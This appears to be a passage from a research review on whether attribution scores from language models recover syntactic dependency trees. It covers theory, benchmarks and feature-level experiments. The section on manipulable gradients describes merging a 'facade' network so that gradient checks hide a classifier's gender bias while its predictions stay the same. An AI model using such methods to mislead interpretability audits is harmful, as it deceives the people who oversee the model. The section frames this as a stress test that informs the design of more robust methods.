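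Hoover and colleagues ask whether the match would improve if training limited how much context a model could use for each prediction. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (Shen, 2022) provides some evidence that a related restriction helps. Shen built a transformer-like model around a dependency graph in which each word has exactly one parent, and trained it to predict masked words without any gold trees. The resulting graphs were close to expert annotation, but the direction of the links was unstable. UAS varied a lot between training sets of different sizes, while UUAS did not. The model used the graph without its directions, so nothing in training favored one direction over the other.

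### Structure that pairwise scores can miss

A model can also learn a dependency that barely shows up in the scores for pairs of words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, trained small masked models on an artificial language. Its sentences have seven tokens, and some contain a three-token pattern, either BAA or ABA, where A and B are categories of 20 tokens each. A token of category M accompanies BAA, and a token of category N accompanies ABA. Both patterns contain two As and one B, so counting which tokens occur together can't distinguish M from N.

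The model separated A from B after 4,000 training steps and M from N after 39,200. In a control language, where ABA accompanied both categories, the model never separated M from N, even with 15 times as much training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first learned the patterns and then treated each one as a unit with its own typical context.

Masking pairs of tokens would mostly miss this. If we hide the M token and any one token of BAA, the other two usually still identify the pattern, so hiding that token doesn't change the prediction of the M token. The exception is an M token directly before BAA, because hiding it and the last A leaves a B and an A that also fit ABA followed by N. In every other position, a perfect model of this language would give a pairwise masking score of zero between the M token and each token of the pattern, although the pattern determines the category.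 English has similar redundancy in phrases like "these keys", where both words mark the plural.

### Zero derivatives and discrete words

A mathematical result seems to justify using derivatives to measure conditional dependence. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Precision Matrix for Scalable Estimation of Nonparametric Markov Networks*, describe it for continuous variables with a smooth and strictly positive density $p$. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when

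$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

They also prove a version for one discrete and one continuous variable. Applied to a language model that predicts a word from a context containing an embedding $x_j$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big[\log p(w \mid x_j, R) - \log p(w' \mid x_j, R)\big] = 0$$

for all possible words $w$ and $w'$, all values of $x_j$ and every context $R$. The left side is the contrastive gradient that Yin and Neubig used to compare "are" with "is". Of all the first-order scores, it therefore has the closest connection to conditional independence.

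The embedding of a word is a discrete variable, with only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose the log-odds of "are" over "is" follow $\sin(2\pi t)$ along the line from one word's embedding at $t=0$ to another's at $t=1$. The log-odds are zero at both words, so replacing one with the other has no effect on the verb, yet the slope at each word is $2\pi$, or about 6.3. A large gradient therefore doesn't establish that the prediction depends on which word is there. Nor does a zero gradient establish that the prediction is independent of the word, because the model's response may be saturated.

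For discrete variables, Zheng and colleagues replace the derivative with a difference. Two words are independent given the rest exactly when

$$\log p(a,b,R) - \log p(a',b,R) - \log p(a,b',R) + \log p(a',b',R) = 0$$

for all words $a, a'$ in one position, all words $b, b'$ in the other, and every context $R$. As an example, let the noun be "key" or "keys" and the verb "is" or "are". If each matching combination has a probability of 0.45 and each mismatch 0.05, the difference is $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3 bits. Computing it requires substituting words, which gradients are meant to avoid.

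Both conditions must also hold for every value and every context, but a gradient score is computed from only one sentence. *Learning non-Gaussian graphical models via Hessian scores and triangular transport* (2021) addresses this for continuous data by averaging the squared mixed derivative over the whole distribution. It relates the size of this average to conditional mutual information for distributions that satisfy a further condition. One could average gradient scores over plausible substitutes for both words, as Jian and Reddy did with attention weights.

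Masking avoids the problem of points between words, but it also tests only one sentence. A large contextual PMI shows that the model's prediction depends on the word, but a value of zero doesn't show that the positions are independent, as in the example of "the" and a plural noun.

These methods can still work well when the goal is to find the statistical structure itself. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, trained an estimator of conditional mutual information on the hidden states of masked models and recovered known constraints in Sudoku grids and proteins. The rules of Sudoku determine which cells restrict each other, so the dependence between cells is the structure to be recovered. Because a parse tree is partly a convention, the weakest premise is probably that the links linguists draw are the strongest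 statistical dependencies in a sentence.

### Sentences that separate the two explanations

Most linked words are also associated, so accuracy on ordinary text can't show which of the two a score follows. Oh and Schuler's regression found a contribution from both. Some sentences pull them apart:

| Comparison | If scores follow syntax | If scores follow association |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse whom the doctor praised arrived", then the same sentence with "plumber" for "doctor" | "Nurse" has higher scores with "praised" and "arrived" than with "doctor", and the tree stays the same with "plumber" | "Nurse" has its highest score with "doctor", and this score falls with "plumber" |
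| "These old wooden cabinets" and "the old wooden cabinets" | Both determiners have their highest score with "cabinets" | "These" may link to "cabinets" because it marks number, but "the" does not |
| "Several ravens flew out of their nests to confront the invading mongoose", then the same sentence with "pigs" for "ravens" and "shrubbery" for "mongoose" | Both sentences get the same tree | Links such as "pigs"–"flew" and "invading"–"shrubbery" weaken or disappear |

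"Doctor" and "nurse" are in separate clauses and have no direct syntactic link. "Doctor" is also closer to "nurse" than either verb is, so a preference for nearby words could not produce the syntactic result. Starting the sentence with "At the hospital" would also test Zhang and Hashimoto's theory. Once the rest of the sentence makes the topic clear, the score between "doctor" and "nurse" should shrink, but the score between "nurse" and "arrived" should not.

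The informative determiner is "the", since a high score for "these" is consistent with both explanations. A little evidence already supports the syntactic one. In Hoover and colleagues' experiments, BERT large recovered 52% of determiner links, the same as the neighbour chain, but DistilBERT recovered 64%. At least 12 points of that must come from determiners separated from their nouns, as in the phrase with "old wooden". DistilBERT's scores might still be partly due to determiners like "these", so one would need to count "the" separately.

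The sentence about pigs comes from the same paper, which presents it as less probable than the one about ravens but syntactically identical. If its tree came out worse, the scores might be following association, or the model might process strange sentences badly. Probes tested on invented words have the same ambiguity. An agreement test with the same vocabulary can help by checking whether the model gives "confront" a higher probability than "confronts" after "The pigs near the nest". If it does, and the scores still fail to link "pigs" to "confront", they have missed a dependency that is reflected in the model's predictions. If the model no longer gives the right verb form a higher probability, we can't tell from this sentence which explanation is correct.

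## Whether attribution scores show what the model uses

An attribution score is faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. Agreement with a gold tree doesn't measure faithfulness. The models that Michaelov and Arnett followed went through a period of matching verbs to the nearest noun. During that period, faithful scores would have linked the verb to "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and given a wrong tree. Scores that just favoured neighbouring words could give a fairly accurate tree without reflecting the model's computation.

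Faithful scores can fail to recover the syntax tree even when the model follows the grammar perfectly. In a language of balanced brackets, the next closing bracket after "[()" has to be "]", and the grammar pairs it with "[" alone. But if we delete the ")", the next closing bracket has to be ")". The correct prediction therefore depends on the deleted bracket, which is outside the pair, so a faithful score for that bracket has to be nonzero even in a perfect model.

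### Altering gradients without altering predictions

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered classifiers so that their gradients highlight irrelevant words but their predictions hardly change. They took a BERT model trained for a task such as judging film reviews and trained a second, smaller transformer, the facade, to rate all answers as equally likely but to have large gradients at chosen words, either the first word or common words like "the". They then merged the two networks into one model that runs both and adds their outputs. Because the facade favours no answer, the original network still determines the prediction, even though most of the gradient comes from the facade.

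A function's gradient can change a lot while its value barely changes, even with only one input. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,t)$ to a function of $t$ changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope at $t=0$ by 10.

On film reviews, merging the facade into the model left 99% of its answers unchanged. But the share of sentences in which the first word had the highest gradient-times-input score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. Another classifier distinguished surgeons from physicians partly by gender. The facade cut the average score of gendered pronouns from 15% above that of other words to 56% below, which would hide the bias from anyone who checked the gradients. In principle, a developer could also train a facade whose gradients match a parser's trees, so that gradient scores would give an accurate tree even for a model that ignored syntax.

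Wang and colleagues describe this experiment as a worst-case stress test. Ordinary training doesn't reward misleading gradients, so the experiment shows only that gradients can mislead. A milder mismatch does arise without manipulation. Zhang and colleagues recovered protein contacts less well from small changes to a residue than from replacing it.

Some methods are harder to manipulate. Integrated gradients average the slope over a long path, so small ripples mostly cancel. On film reviews, they ranked the first word highest in only 2.8% of sentences after the merger, but this rose to 47.8% when the researchers had also trained the original network to have small gradients. Masking uses only the model's outputs, so the facade barely affects it. The researchers recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. If gradients and masking both link "keys" to "are" in the same model,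 ripples in the gradient are unlikely to explain the link.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients and Shapley values can be useless for inferring how a model responds to changes near the actual input. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

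With a single input number, completeness alone can force a method to give the same score to two functions that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Take $f(t)=t$ and $h(t)=3t-2t^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so a complete method gives both a score of 1. But at the actual input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $h$ has a slope of −1. Raising the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $h$, and we can't tell from the score which function we have.

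The theorem generalises this. Choose an input, one of its features, and two ways the model might respond as that feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value. Someone then tries to decide between the two responses from the attribution scores alone. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one response when it is the true one, specificity is the chance of recognising the other, and each refers to the model for which that chance is lowest. Then

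$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 50% for each. A test with a sensitivity of 90% can have a specificity of at most 10%.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

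The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- **Plain gradients.** They aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they are perfectly reliable for detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. This is little help with syntax, because replacing "keys" with "key" is not a small change.
- **Trained networks.** The result is about the worst case among all the functions a network could compute, and training may produce only well-behaved ones. In experiments on five sets of tabular data and three of images, integrated gradients and Shapley values were still close to random guessing in almost every test. The researchers didn't test text, and their image features were single pixels, which carry much less information than words.
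- **Questions about the baseline itself.** With "key" as the baseline for "keys" and the other words fixed, integrated gradients give the exact effect of swapping the two. But running the model on both sentences gives the same number with less computation.
- **Repeated runs of the model.** If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, then $n$ random changes to a feature within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-(1-2\varepsilon/L\delta)^n$, without false alarms. For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for 90%.

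The last option is far more practical for grammatical number, because an English noun is either singular or plural. One extra run is enough to test whether the number of "keys" affects the verb in a given sentence.

### Many networks for one language

Another difficulty with attention weights is that very different weights can solve the same task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language of balanced brackets with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. One might instead expect a closing bracket to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

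Suppose the first layer represents an opening bracket by a vector $v$ and the matching closing bracket by $-v$. When the second layer averages all the vectors so far, every completed pair cancels and only the unmatched opening brackets remain. A feed-forward block can then compute which one to close. The attention weights in this network don't reflect the bracket structure, even though the network follows it. Networks trained with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy.

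Ordinary training doesn't consistently produce one attention pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from 40 random starting points on strings with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The researchers measured the difference between two models' attention patterns as the sum of squared differences between their attention weights. On one test string, this difference averaged 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth.

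There is also a proof that inspecting a single weight matrix can mislead. For any chosen matrix, a large random transformer can be pruned into two models that share that matrix but approximate different functions.

These results don't rule out interpretable attention. Clark and colleagues' attention head for objects, for example, follows a real regularity in BERT. But a model without such a head might still represent the relation, and finding one doesn't explain how the whole model works. Wen and colleagues say their findings don't conflict with research that traces how a network's parts work together. Their trained models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of the variety may come from models that had learned different incomplete rules.

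Gradients and masking largely avoid this objection because they measure a word's effect through the whole network. Two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same gradients, even if their internal computations differ. But networks that give the same output for every well-formed string may still have different gradients, which depend on the outputs at points between word embeddings, and may give different outputs for the damaged strings that masking creates.

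### Ablation tests on recent causal models

In Liu and colleagues' ablation tests, ranking by gradients did much better than a random order. Other recent tests on causal models of 4 to 8 billion parameters are less favourable to gradients.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on completing facts, answering questions about a passage and judging film reviews. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test with all the other tokens replaced instead. Good scores give a low probability in the first test and a high one in the second. The table shows the difference between the two results, summarised over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

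| Score | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged over heads | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient is barely distinguishable from a random order, and averaged attention beats every gradient score. Layer-wise Target Propagation, the researchers' own method, does best. It starts from the output vector of the correct token and passes it back through the network, dividing credit at each attention head between the queries, keys and values.

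Integrated gradients clearly beat the plain gradient here, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests. Both groups removed tokens by setting them to zero, but their tasks differed (Liu and colleagues used ordinary text and translation), and they may also have reduced the gradient vector to a single number in different ways. A ranking of gradient methods from one set of tasks evidently doesn't hold for another.

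The design of a test can affect the result more than the scores do. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got a better result, 0.132 compared with less than 0.09 for the gradient methods, because the model had more text to work with.

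For each method, their correction raises all the scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, taking square roots changes scores of 0.81 and 0.09 to 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6. The table shows the corrected results, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better in every column.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B: keep | Llama-3.1-8B: remove | Mistral-7B: keep | Mistral-7B: remove |
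|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |

The three gradient methods now beat random scores in three of the four columns, but not when the test removes important words from Mistral's input. Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target share of words was above about half. The scores therefore seem better at separating useful words from useless ones than at finding the few most important words. But building a dependency tree requires finding the single best head for each word.

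*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) compared gradients with AT2, a trained combination of attention weights. AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head by predicting what happens when random parts of the input are missing. It consistently beat the gradient norm on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and took less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. Training AT2 took the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes for each model.

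None of these benchmarks tests grammar. A method could rank the words of a film review badly and still find the subject of a verb, so the results give reason for caution about gradients in general but don't measure how well gradients recover syntax.

### Judging one perturbation by another

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a word's influence as the effect of removing it, and they both train and test AT2 on removals. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict removal effects with little compute, which AT2 does for texts that weren't in its training data. But the test is circular as a general test of faithfulness, because it assumes that removing a word shows what the model did with it.

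The assumption that removing a word shows how much the model used it affects every comparison between gradients and masking. If the test removes words one at a time, a method that does the same will get a perfect score by definition, and any gradient that disagrees will be counted as wrong. But removal can be wrong too, because it understates the influence of redundant words. In "These keys are", both "These" and "keys" mark the plural, so removing either one may barely change the prediction even if the model used both.

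Small decisions in the test can favour one method over another. In one version of Huang and Chan's test, the model recomputes its attention weights after the words are removed. In the other, it keeps the weights from the original text. The second version makes the same assumption as the frozen variant of the gradient, so it can't show what that variant leaves out. Replacing words with zero vectors similarly favours methods that use the zero vector as their baseline. It also gives the model an input unlike ordinary text, so a large change in the output may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

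Testing attribution scores on a small model with a known rule avoids the circularity, but success there may not carry over to English. Alternatively, we can make a change whose correct effect we know from grammar.

### Changing the head word

If a tree links "keys" to "are", we can test that link by replacing words in the sentence. Replacing "keys" with "key" should make "is" more likely than "are". Replacing "keys" with "doors", or "cabinet" with "cabinets", should leave "are" more likely. The inputs are all ordinary English, and grammar determines the right verb form independently of any attribution method.

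Changing "cabinet" will have some effect, since attractors influence even models that usually choose the right verb. It is therefore useful to compare this effect with that of changing the subject. If changing the attractor has the larger effect, the model isn't following the dependency, even if the recovered tree includes it.

Relations without agreement need a different change, which for objects can be replacing the verb. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did this with "After the politician signed the bill". The next token can be a comma if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or "was" if it is the subject of a new clause. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, should favour the comma, while "arrived", which can't have one, should favour "was". Pythia-70m, a causal model with 70 million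 parameters, shifted in the right direction in both cases, although "arrived" only made the two continuations about equally likely.

Replacing a word also changes other properties, such as meaning and frequency. A more precise experiment keeps the words the same and changes only the internal signal thought to carry the relation. In the study of Gemma 2B, changing the subject-number signal switched the verb between singular and plural. Because any large disturbance inside a network might change its output, the experiment also needs a control in which other signals are changed by a similar amount. Those changes should not affect the verb.

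### Features behind incremental sentence processing

Hanna and Mueller ran this kind of experiment on garden path sentences, which seem to have one structure until a later word reveals another. They used two types. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue as described above. "The guitarist knew the song" can end there, with "the song" as the object, or continue with "was", which makes "the song" a subject.

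They first broke down Pythia's hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the important features, they multiplied each feature's activation by its gradient, averaged over values between zero and that activation, which gives an integrated-gradient score for internal features instead of words. They selected 65 features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences, and labelled each one by looking at the texts that activated it.

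Many later-layer features were syntactic. Some were active on subjects, some on objects and others at possible ends of a subordinate clause, and they favoured the reading that their labels suggest. But most of the selected features were in the embeddings or the first two layers, and each responded to one word. One was active only on "the", which fits both readings equally well, but such features still affected the choice between them. Other features had no clear interpretation.

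The researchers then changed the syntactic features directly. In the politician sentences, they turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the signal for the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". This reversed Pythia's preference for the comma. In the guitarist sentences, the opposite kind of change made it prefer the object reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case.

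This is good evidence that the features can control the prediction, but weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute, because the researchers set them to 2.0, about five to seven times their average activation on these sentences. The selected features also don't account for the model's full behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that they reproduce the whole model's preference between the continuations, they scored 0.20 for the guitarist sentences and 3.48 for the politician sentences. The second score suggests that the omitted features push strongly the other way. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features.

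More than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. A probe trained to recover dependency links also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last. A single tree extracted at this point would show the politician either signing the bill or not, but the model seems to represent both possibilities.

Finally, Hanna and Mueller asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about complete sentences, for instance whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Gemma answered 83% of these questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for the other. The features behind its answers barely overlapped with the features that had predicted the next word, and changing the earlier syntactic features had little effect on accuracy. The most important features for the answers weren't related to either parse. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", including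 some that were active on phrases such as "Of course". Evidence that Gemma uses a dependency to predict the next word therefore doesn't show that it uses the same dependency to answer a question about the sentence.
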